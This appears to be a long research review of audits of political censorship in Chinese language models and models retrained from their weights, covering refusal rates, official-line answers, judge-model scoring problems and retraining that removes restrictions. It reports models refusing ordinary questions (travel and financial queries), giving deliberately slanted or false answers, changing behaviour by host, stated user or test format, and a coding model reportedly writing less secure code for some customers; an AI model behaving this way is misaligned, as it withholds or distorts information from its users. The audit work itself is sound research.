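A critic could object that these audits treat Western answers as neutral. If American models and sources are the standard, a Chinese model will look slanted whenever it disagrees with them. An auditor in Beijing could use Chinese models and sources as the standard instead, and American models would then look slanted.

*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) comes close to doing so. Its judge model scores answers out of 5 on "the mainstream ideology and values in China". An answer gets 1 if it contradicts those values, fails to represent the Chinese position or contains false information. On Frank's scale, 1 means neutral and 5 means pure propaganda. Judges using the two scales could each follow their instructions perfectly and still prefer different answers, so validating a judge shows that it applies a standard consistently, but not that the standard is right.

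The objection is therefore serious for slant scores, and it also applies to methods that use other models as the standard. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that their comparison models were mostly Western and that a different set could change the result. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* counts an omission when a model leaves out something, such as an accusation of a crime, that at least 80% of models mention. The paper cautions that its mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by other models. On crimes, the panel reached this level of agreement for only 9 of 57 political figures born in China. Buyl and colleagues also found differences among American models, so there is no single Western standard to adopt.

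Refusal gaps depend much less on the auditor's politics. If a model explains what happened at Kent State but refuses to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square, a Chinese official and an American journalist can both count one answer and one refusal, though they may disagree about whether the refusal is justified or whether the two events are comparable.

Many factual errors can be identified regardless of political views. An answer that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is wrong, whatever one thinks of his politics. People are more likely to disagree about which facts an answer must include. A Chinese official might accept that Gao Yu was arrested but deny that a short description of her has to mention it. Omissions are therefore harder to score impartially than false statements.

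The openness score in the matched-pair example combines refusals, factual errors and slant, so the objection still partly applies to it. An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting the three separately and by choosing controls that embarrass Western governments. With such controls, a judge biased towards official American positions would probably give high scores to evasive answers about internment or Kent State, and human coders could catch the mistake.

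## What audits of released models have found

Auditors agree that Chinese models restrict political answers more than models from other countries do, but they disagree about how much. In 2025, two research teams tested DeepSeek's R1 on topics from the same archive of censored Chinese articles. One found restrictions on 13% of topics, while the other found that R1 restricted more than 90% of its answers on most topics. Much of the gap probably comes from how the teams worded their questions and scored the answers.

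### Refusals, length and accuracy

In a February 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers. Baichuan's averaged 172 characters, the lowest of the nine. The Chinese models still wrote less on average when the researchers left out refusals, so the shortness of refusals doesn't fully explain the difference.

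The models ranked differently on accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% of Baichuan's and ChatGLM's, a rate no worse than that of the American models. Baichuan's model mostly withheld answers, while DeepSeek's both withheld them and gave false or empty ones. If no response was counted as both a refusal and completely inaccurate, adding the two rates narrows the gap between Baichuan and DeepSeek from 24 percentage points to about 10.

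Restrictions sometimes affected questions with no obvious political content. DeepSeek's model refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The researchers sent their questions through APIs, so their figures miss some restrictions that app users encounter. In manual tests, certain questions made Ernie Bot end the conversation and erase it from the user's history.

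### Whether the rules cause the difference

Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish that regulation caused the differences it found. It compares existing models, and the Chinese and American ones differ in training text, budgets and customers as well as in the laws that apply to them.

The study tested some of these alternatives. If Chinese models were weaker, or if Chinese customers preferred terse assistants, the gap between Chinese and American models should also appear on less sensitive questions. On the 30 questions of that kind, the gap in refusals was much smaller, and the two groups of models wrote answers of similar length.

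Release timing is weaker evidence that the rules increased refusals. The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three later Chinese models. American models changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and its developers may have been less inclined to restrict it regardless of the rules.

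There is also some direct evidence of official pressure. Between April and July 2025, the Chinese internet regulator ran a campaign against abuses of AI. According to its own account, which Pan and Xu quote, companies including 360 and DeepInsight improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This evidence concerns service filters, so it doesn't show how much of the restriction in the models' weights also comes from official pressure.

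If state content rules cause the refusals, then refusals should depend more on what concerns the Chinese state than on how dangerous a request seems in general. In a September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused the same requests far more often when the setting was China, which supports this. The study also included two small open-weight models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, is Chinese, so Liu and colleagues reported their comparisons by country both with and without it in the Chinese group.

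Frank's matched pairs gave a similar result. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model restricted the question about China but not its Western counterpart. Only one of many models had to do this for a pair to count, but the result suggests that the restrictions extend well beyond a few notorious subjects.

Companies can also make their models cautious about home-country politicians when no state rule requires it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested 14 models, mostly from 2024, by asking them to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United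 States and other developed countries. No American law requires this, so Google presumably chose to be careful about politicians whom many of its users know.

YandexGPT refused to answer a question in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president. It replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to a search page.

Models under the same national rules can also restrict answers in different ways. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted facts that most other models mentioned. This evidence is limited because it covers only nine people born in China. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had some of the highest omission rates and also wrote relatively short answers, so brevity may partly explain the omissions.

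China's content rules are still the most plausible main cause of the pattern in Chinese models, because the gap is largest on the subjects the rules cover and the regulator has demonstrably made companies change their products. But none of these audits compares a model with a version the same developer built without having to follow the rules, which would be the most direct test.

### Why two audits of R1 disagree

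To compare subjects without selecting questions that R1 was already known to restrict, Naseh and colleagues had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects and counted all of R1's answers. R1 restricted all 30 answers on 66 subjects and more than 90% of answers on 86. The lowest rates were 77% for the Dalai Lama, 73% for a category covering smog and the Lei Yang case, a death in police custody, and 67% for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

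These rates are rough, since a result of 30 restricted answers out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of about 90%. The subjects also came from censored articles, so the results apply to heavily censored topics rather than Chinese politics in general.

When the researchers translated their English questions into Chinese, refusals made up 0.02% of R1's restricted answers, an even smaller share than in English. The rest followed the official line.

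Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from the same archive. Through DeepSeek's own interface, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Together, these 84 topics make up 13% of the total.

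The evasive answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated some criticism but suppressed posts that might bring people together to protest. R1 answered questions on every technology and environment topic without either kind of restriction.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement between the two audits. An answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China still mentions Taiwan, so it passes a keyword test, but Naseh and colleagues would count it as restricted. Scoring doesn't explain why R1 typically skipped its reasoning on the questions they counted as restricted but wrote relevant reasoning on all but 12 of the topics in the other audit. One possible reason is that a vague request for comment on a social issue triggers the restriction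 less often than a direct question.

Naseh's team obtained the higher rates from R1 itself, so Qiu and colleagues' explanation that these rates came from smaller models distilled from R1 is mistaken.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to measure what R1's answers left out. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and compared the wording. On many topics, R1's answers lacked words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency". They used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers linked to the vocabulary of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

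This part of the audit is less convincing. If V3 receives several paragraphs of reasoning without a question, it may review the reasoning instead of answering. The missing words also included "comment", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", words one would expect in a review. V3 also has political restrictions, so its reply may not be a good standard for an unrestricted answer. "Innovation" is common in all sorts of Chinese writing, not just propaganda.

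### Chinese models in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 hand-picked questions. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the test, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest they repeated the official line, changed the subject or refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers in 70% of cases and the French model Mistral Small in 92%.

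Even Claude fell 30 points short of a perfect score, so Chinese rules can't explain all of a Chinese model's shortfall. The 29-point gap between Claude and the best Chinese model is a better estimate of the rules' effect, though it depends on which foreign model is used for comparison. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it benefits if Chinese competitors look bad. However, it published its method and sample answers, so others can check the scoring.

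The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions that didn't concern China, though some political slant remained. When asked about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's management of the internet.

Two weeks later, the testing company Vals AI reported more mixed results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes hundreds of open-ended questions put to Chinese, American and other models in five languages. Some Chinese models openly criticized China. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively.

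Vals AI scored answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). The order of models in its main chart suggests that the national groups overlap, with South Korea's Solar Pro 4 among the Chinese models and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro among the Western ones. The scale measures opinion as well as missing information, so an answer with a lower score is not always more accurate. An answer counts as favourable if it agrees with an official position, portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective or sides with government authority.

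A model's score can switch between positive and negative depending on how the auditor counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100, criticises China in 30 answers (scored −1) and sides with Beijing in 10 (scored +1). Its average is −0.2 if refusals count as neutral, +0.4 if they count as favourable to China and −0.5 if the auditor leaves them out. Vals AI lets readers choose among these three methods. The choice matters most for DeepSeek, whose latest model often refuses political questions. According to Jarvis AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro also refused about two thirds of the questions Aleph Alpha asked it.

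Another result from the autumn concerns Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to the model in Chinese, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. A judge model classified 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87%) as censored. That is far above any refusal rate in the original study, but the judge could also count answers that weren't refusals, and the 87% excludes the less sensitive questions, which lowered the original rates.

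Interpretic AI also publishes a version of Qwen with the restrictions removed, so it has a stake in reporting a striking result. It didn't identify its judge model or mention any human checks, and the anoni.net community had found no independent replication by 1 November.

Also in October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported research in which Qwen failed to acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS put Qwen's downloads at more than three billion and named Airbnb and Uber among its users. Its summary that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square" is probably misleading. Casademunt and colleagues got two Qwen3 models to state many facts that they normally suppressed, so a model can fail to mention an event it has learned about.

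### Hosts, instructions and tasks

Like R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 answers differently depending on the host. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the model refused 20 purely financial questions through Moonshot's own interface but answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through an intermediary called NanoGPT. The likely cause is a filter on Moonshot's interface, since restrictions in the weights would normally have appeared on both routes.

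Such refusals seem to affect ordinary work only rarely. In that study, eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts at financial questions, and only 18 refusals remained in the final data. Including the 20 from Moonshot's interface, the rate was about 0.16%. Company reports mention disputed territories and politicians, so a refusal could still deprive an analyst of an important answer, but a refusal rate of 60% or 87% on sensitive questions is a poor guide to how useful a model would be to a bank.

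Earlier Qwen models also varied by host. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, the public research project SpeechMap found in May 2025 that the open-weight Qwen3 models had widespread restrictions on questions critical of China. The restrictions were strongest in Chinese, but they also appeared in English and, less consistently, in Finnish. The commercial Qwen-Max returned many error messages too, which SpeechMap took as a sign of another layer of censorship in the interface.

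Instructions can change a model's answers even when the host stays the same. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally became less favourable to Beijing when told that a company in the United States was using them. They typically refused less and gave fewer official-line answers when run inside coding-agent software. Forcing models to answer only yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially and led more of them to reason about what the test expected. An audit of short, isolated questions may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves as an agent in an American company.

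Refusals can also make a restricted model look safe. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will assist with information operations, so a refusal normally improves a model's score. As a check, the researchers gave 19 models 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten models treated these much like other political topics, with compliance dropping by less than 10 points. The researchers concluded that political censorship explained part of the apparent caution of models from two Chinese developers.

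### Are refusals giving way to official-line answers?

Several researchers argue that newer Chinese models refuse less and repeat the official line more. The most detailed evidence is in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, an August 2026 study of nine open-weight models that can read images. The researchers showed the models 200 politically sensitive or related pictures, asked about some of the same subjects in text alone, and collected 21,708 responses. Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

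| Model | Official-line answers | Refusals | Median length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

The study's category is slightly broader than the official-line answers described so far, because it includes responses that give accurate facts but also promote the government's account. The most common method was to replace a sensitive subject with a harmless one, as when a model described tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a "military parade" that conveyed national pride.

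A reader who gets an official-line answer may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal. Automatic checks can also miss these answers. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the official-line answers, so an auditor using it on the Qwen series would have missed most of the increase.

Between the first and last generation, refusals fell by about 4 percentage points while official-line answers rose by about 28. Most of the added official-line answers must therefore have replaced responses that were neither refusals nor propaganda.

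Better image recognition could explain part of the rise. The researchers found that whether a model repeated the official line depended on its recognising a picture's subject. A model that doesn't recognise the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks will probably just describe a man and some tanks. Newer models also wrote about four times as much, which gave them more opportunities to include a government's account. The four models also differ somewhat in size, and the last has a different architecture.

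The scoring is uncertain too. Human experts agreed only modestly on which answers followed the official line. The two judge models missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher than the table shows. If the judges recognised official-line content more easily in long answers, they would also have exaggerated the trend.

Audits of text models give mixed evidence that Chinese models are shifting from refusing political questions to giving official-line answers. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead, as would be expected if developers were trying to meet the Chinese standard's limit on refusing ordinary questions. But DeepSeek seems to have moved toward refusal. Official-line answers made up 97% of the restricted answers that Naseh and colleagues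 collected from R1 in 2025, whereas V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions in 2026. The two tests used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The kind of request may matter as much as the model's age. The Chinese models that refused most of Liu and colleagues' requests set in China were current ones, and some of those requests were for practical help, such as organising a petition. A model can answer questions about Taiwan with the official line, but a request for a petition plan has no obvious official answer. A developer might well train a model to repeat the government's position on history and still refuse to help with protests.

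There is evidence of a shift away from refusals in one series of image models and perhaps in several developers' text models, but not in Chinese models generally.

### Western models that favour Beijing in Chinese

Models from countries without such content rules can also give answers that follow the Chinese government's line, especially in Chinese. In the image study, the two Western models gave official-line answers in 1.6% of responses in English and 6.4% in Chinese, compared with 7.1% and 18.7% for the seven Chinese models. Ozerov found the same pattern in most American and Chinese models, with a much larger difference between languages in the Chinese models.

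Waight and colleagues found that models tend to describe a country with little press freedom more favourably in that country's language. A likely cause is state media in the training text, which the researchers found in openly available collections. Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* describes China's export of AI training data as another way for official versions of events to reach foreign chatbots.

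Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Hong Kong and Taiwan mainly use Traditional ones, so mainland censorship affects Simplified text more. Ahmed and colleagues compared Western models' answers in the two scripts and found signs of censorship in the Simplified ones. Ozerov also found that answers in Simplified Chinese were slightly more favourable to Beijing. This suggests that the training text matters, though a model may also treat Simplified characters as a sign that its reader is in mainland China. Some models did become more favourable to Beijing when told that a mainland company was using them.

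Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. In Chinese, Mistral Medium, built by the French developer Mistral, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, although that comparison involved far fewer answers. American models denied the camps in only 2 of 138 answers. Something more specific to Mistral's data or training is probably involved, because the American models would likely deny the camps more often if state media on the open web were the whole explanation.

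Western models can also repeat Beijing's position in routine work. When given tasks that were only loosely political, some models in Ozerov's tests, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Someone who asks for a map or a form may not notice one such word in a label.

Language complicates comparisons between Chinese and Western models. In the image study, the gap between Chinese models answering in Chinese and Western models answering in English is 17.1 percentage points. It is 12.3 points when both groups answer in Chinese. The first figure combines the effects of language and of who made the model, while the second largely removes the effect of language.

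The second figure better estimates what Chinese developers' choices add, but it doesn't measure how far the answers depart from the facts. If state media has influenced both groups of models, subtracting one from the other removes part of Beijing's influence from the result. If a Western model repeats the same false claim as a Chinese one, the comparison could even make the Chinese model look unrestricted. An auditor who wants to know how well a model informs Chinese-speaking readers should therefore check its answers against independently established facts.

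## Models built on Chinese weights: what retraining keeps and removes

When a company retrains a Chinese model for its own purposes, some of the political restrictions often survive. The amount varies widely, even between models that start from the same weights. Retraining specifically to remove the restrictions reportedly works much better, with restricted answers falling below 5%, but nearly all of those figures come from the companies that did the retraining.

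### Why unrelated training leaves restrictions in place

Suppose a Japanese company continues training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on Japanese novels and encyclopaedia articles. The texts don't pair questions about Tiananmen Square with answers, so this training doesn't directly encourage or discourage refusing to answer them.

Let L be the quantity that training minimises on the new texts, and let R be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular restricted answer. After one training step of size η, R changes by roughly

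ΔR ≈ −η (∇L · ∇R)

Here ∇L lists how much L would rise if each weight increased slightly, and ∇R does the same for R. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the weights that matter most for Japanese prose have little effect on the refusal, or if positive and negative products cancel out, the sum is close to zero and the refusal remains.

The sum is rarely exactly zero, and small changes can add up over thousands of steps. The type of training data probably matters too. Unlike novels, examples of an assistant answering questions directly have something in common with a direct answer about Tiananmen Square. That may be why Qwen3 became more truthful when Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary chat data.

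What a company inherits also depends on which version of a model it retrains. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models in two versions, one fresh from pretraining and one fine-tuned as an assistant. Starting from the pretrained version avoids any restrictions Alibaba added in fine-tuning, but both versions share any gaps in the pretraining text.

### Japanese and Southeast Asian models

By the end of July 2025, six Japanese companies had released at least 19 open-weight models built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested four of the Qwen-based models, 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. Each model received the same 300 questions in Chinese, from a practice set that CESI and Fudan University had published for China's safety tests. The questions were about overthrowing the state, harming China's security or image, and separatism.

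The researchers counted refusals and "reservations", meaning answers with a phrase such as "as an AI language model".

| Group | Models | Average rate of refusal or reservation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% | 67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives | 4 | 11.7% | 0% | 35.7% |
| Western (Llama) | 4 | 5.8% | 0% | 21.3% |

The averages for the two smaller groups each depend heavily on one model. Derivatives A and B never refused or expressed a reservation, while derivative C did so 11% of the time and derivative D 35.7%. Derivative D shows that a company outside China can retrain Qwen and still release a model that avoids more than a third of these questions. Without D, the derivatives' average would be 3.7%, and without Llama 2 13B, the Western average would be about 0.5%. The study therefore doesn't show that Japanese derivatives are generally more restricted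 than Western models.

The amount of restriction that retraining removed is harder to estimate because the researchers didn't name the four derivatives or compare each one with its base model. The nine Qwen models tested had rates from 29.7% to 67.0%. Derivative D kept most of the restriction if it came from Qwen 2.5 32B, which had a rate of 44.7%, but a little over half if it came from Qwen 14B, which had a rate of 64.7%.

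Continued pretraining on Japanese text can't by itself explain why two of the four derivatives had no measured restriction and one had a great deal, because the developers had done it to all four. Ito and Takaguchi leave the question open, but one possible explanation is that A and B started from pretrained versions of Qwen. The two oldest Llama models, which had no assistant fine-tuning, gave at most one refusal in 300 answers.

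The scoring could miss many restricted answers because it searched for a list of phrases such as "sorry" and "cannot answer", and an answer that repeats the official line may contain none of them. Asked how to support divisive actions within Taiwan's democratic movement, derivative C replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China" and that the government opposes separatism. At least in translation, this reply contains none of the listed phrases.

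The researchers also cut off every answer at 100 tokens, only a few sentences, so they would have missed a refusal or an official statement that came later. Nobody can tell from a truncated answer which facts the full one would have left out.

Other features of the test could make models look too restricted. The test counts an answer as a reservation if it begins "as an AI language model", even if it then gives full information. Some questions are requests for help with deception, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a model might refuse because of the deception rather than the topic. Ordinary caution of this kind probably explains much of Llama 2 13B's rate. The questions were also in Chinese, whereas a Japanese company's customers mostly write in Japanese, the language of the additional training.

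Ito and Takaguchi's later study of derivatives from Southeast Asia, *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, drew on the same practice set but partly addressed the scoring problem by adding a judge model to detect evasive answers that contain no refusal phrase. The original Qwen model followed official narratives most closely. Several derivatives followed them less, and the models varied substantially. The reduction found in Japan was therefore probably not just a product of keyword scoring.

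### Models retrained for another job

Some companies retrain Qwen as a "decision model", a small model that rates whether an AI system should answer a request, run a search or take an action. These models show the effects of retraining that is unrelated to writing about politics.

Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, tested 17 of these models for Hirundo, a company that sells a service to remove political restrictions from Chinese models. The test used 496 matched pairs, each with a request about China and a similar one about another country's events, people or groups. Each model rated both requests on a scale of 0 to 100, and the gap is how much more strictly it rated the one about China.

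| Base model | Decision models tested | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 11.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 10.1 | 23.1 |

On the same pairs, OpenAI's decision model had a gap of −0.2 and Google's had one of 5.1. Sixteen of the 17 Qwen-based models had gaps of at least 10, which is good evidence that a political restriction can survive retraining for a different job. The exception, Base Labs' joey-1, had a gap of only 1.3, while another company's model on the same base had a gap of 11.0. Unrelated training therefore sometimes nearly removes the restriction.

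Leybovich attributes the gaps to Qwen and not to the companies that retrained it. This is probably right about most of the effect, but it is too simple. Three models from one developer, vLLM Semantic Router, had the largest gaps among models built on the same bases, which suggests that a company's own training or settings can increase the gap. Google's model also had a moderate gap, though it wasn't built on Chinese weights.

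Hirundo then updated only the Qwen part of each model, which reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in the 16 models that had a substantial one. This fits the explanation that the gap came from Qwen but doesn't prove it, because an update meant to loosen decisions about China could shrink the gap whatever its source. A better test would be for one company to train a Qwen model and a non-Chinese model on identical data and compare their gaps.

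### What closer reading found in derivative models

Refusal counts and ratings reveal little about the content of answers. Colville, Yang and colleagues read answers from ten companies' models for *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study. The companies included Chinese developers and others that had built on Chinese models. The study found that none of the models was completely free of what the Communist Party calls "guidance" of public opinion. It distinguishes "hard propaganda", which states the official line outright, from "soft propaganda", which selects and arranges facts to favour it.

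The study is qualitative, with examples instead of rates. The testers normally repeated a question three times if they doubted the first answer. The finding that "none was completely free" requires only one slanted answer from each model, and some Western models would also give one when questioned in Chinese. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the research. The examples still show what inherited restrictions look like and when they appear.

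#### Qwen and its Japanese derivative

The testers found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages but followed the official line on Tibet and religious freedom. A company that tested it only on Tiananmen might therefore conclude that the model was unrestricted. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. When asked about Xinjiang in English, Qwen3 defended China's actions, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from human rights organisations.

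The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 with government funding. When testers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese on several attempts, listing the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, the model described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position.

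Abeja's model also gave different answers depending on which place name was used. When a question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model described them as held by Japan. When the testers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it described them as Chinese territory since ancient times. Japanese training may have changed the model's usual answer without removing the older one, which a Chinese term could still trigger.

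#### NurAI and a stray apostrophe

NurAI is a chatbot designed to follow Islamic law. The Malaysian company Zetrix AI built it on DeepSeek's V3 with help from DeepSeek staff. When asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave balanced information. When the question misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

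Colville and colleagues interpret this as a reversion to DeepSeek's training. That is plausible, since NurAI's additional training may have covered ordinary wordings better than misspelled ones. But a change in wording can alter a Chinese model's answer even without retraining. Willison (2024) describes tests in which Leonard Lin asked Qwen 2 for Taiwan's political status and got the answer that it had never been a country. The prompt "Tell me about Taiwan" produced the answer that the island had governed itself since 1949. To show that typos in particular cause NurAI to revert, someone would have to try many typos on many questions and compare the results with correctly spelled rewordings of the same questions.

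NurAI's answers on Xinjiang are stronger evidence of inheritance, because Zetrix had no obvious reason to want them. The company was selling to Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. Yet NurAI's answers in Malay and Indonesian about human rights in Xinjiang followed the Chinese government's line. It also refused to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Inheritance isn't the only explanation, because Zetrix's partnership with a Chinese provincial government enterprise gives it a possible reason to want such answers.

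#### Kimi K2 with and without the internet

Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking isn't a derivative, but the testers' results for two copies of it are relevant to companies that build on it. The downloadable copy, tested without internet access, followed the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The copy on Moonshot's international website gave balanced answers on some of the same subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it started to answer from foreign sources, then replaced the answer with a refusal.

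The testers think web access explains the balanced answers. If so, a company can make a restricted model more informative by connecting it to good sources, without changing its weights. But the restricted answers could return if the company later used the model offline or switched to a different search tool.

### Restrictions added by local developers

Some developers outside China have apparently added restrictions that suit their own governments. Colville and colleagues report that Indian companies released DeepSeek-based models in early 2025 that refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. They also tested a model a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. When asked in English, it described abuses in prisons the UAE had run in Yemen, but when asked in Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and repeated the government's denials.

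NurAI's answers about sexuality also changed with the language. When it was asked in English about LGBT rights in Malaysia and Indonesia, its answer emphasised the community's suffering, while its Malay and Indonesian answers urged gay people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. That advice doesn't resemble anything in China's rules, so it probably came from Zetrix's own training, which used material from Islamic scholars.

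A derivative can thus combine restrictions from two countries, and an auditor who tests only Chinese subjects would miss those from the other country. Inherited restrictions can be hard to distinguish from added ones. The Emirati model's language about the prisons resembled Chinese government rhetoric, so its developers may have extended a pattern of evasive answers already present in Qwen, or they may have written the answers themselves. Asking the original Qwen2.5 the same questions about the UAE would help show which explanation is right.

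### Removing restrictions on purpose

A developer who wants an unrestricted model can train directly on the restricted subjects. In the earlier formula, such examples give ∇L a large component that lowers the probability of the restricted answer. Perplexity used this approach in early 2025 to make R1-1776, retraining DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts. Several companies have since published retrained versions of newer models, with before-and-after results.

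*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Interpretic AI's edited version of Qwen3.8-27B gave censored answers to 4 of Pan and Xu's 113 sensitive questions, compared with 98 for the original. On its own set of 500 questions, Hirundo reported that the share of censored answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0% for Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder. On the same set, the share fell from 89.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 2.8% for Hirundo's version, according to Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026).

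The AI company Nous Research used a different measure: the share of answers that presented the Chinese government's account as the model's own. It retrained Qwen3.8-27B on answers in the style of Inkling, an American model from Thinking Machines Lab, and called the result Arete-27B. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the share fell from 22% to 0.9% on 803 English questions.

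| Retrained model | Base model | What the test counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Censored, biased or propagandistic answers to 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The same | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Official account adopted, 803 questions in English | 22% | 0.9% |

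These rates aren't comparable across companies. Interpretic AI and Nous Research started from the same model but reported rates of 86.7% and 22%, respectively, before retraining. Interpretic AI asked in Chinese about people and events chosen for their sensitivity, while Nous Research asked in English about wider themes such as education, the environment and data privacy. Their scoring also differed. The choice of test can therefore change the rate measured before retraining by more than 60 percentage points.

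The results consistently show that targeted retraining greatly reduces restricted answers, and it can work with little data. PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Nous Research's training used about 52.8 million tokens, compared with trillions in a pretraining run. This supports the view that fine-tuning adds much of the restriction and that the model already contains many of the facts it withholds.

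#### Side effects

It seems possible to remove a model's political refusals without weakening useful ones, such as refusals to help build a bomb. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B still refused harmful requests and performed almost as well on general tests after its political refusals were removed. The model must therefore represent the two kinds of refusal at least partly separately.

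Hirundo's patched decision models likewise kept blocking harmful requests, and none lost more than about a point on a public accuracy test. But the patches created new inequality in 303 cases, where a patched model blocked only the request that didn't concern China. In 298 of these, the original model had blocked both requests. The patches therefore made the models more permissive about China specifically, rather than making them apply one standard to all countries.

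Hirundo also claims that removing Qwen3-Coder's political restrictions makes its code safer. The company had the original model write a web service many times, changing only the customer named in its instructions. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the services written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. This difference was no longer statistically significant in the retrained model.

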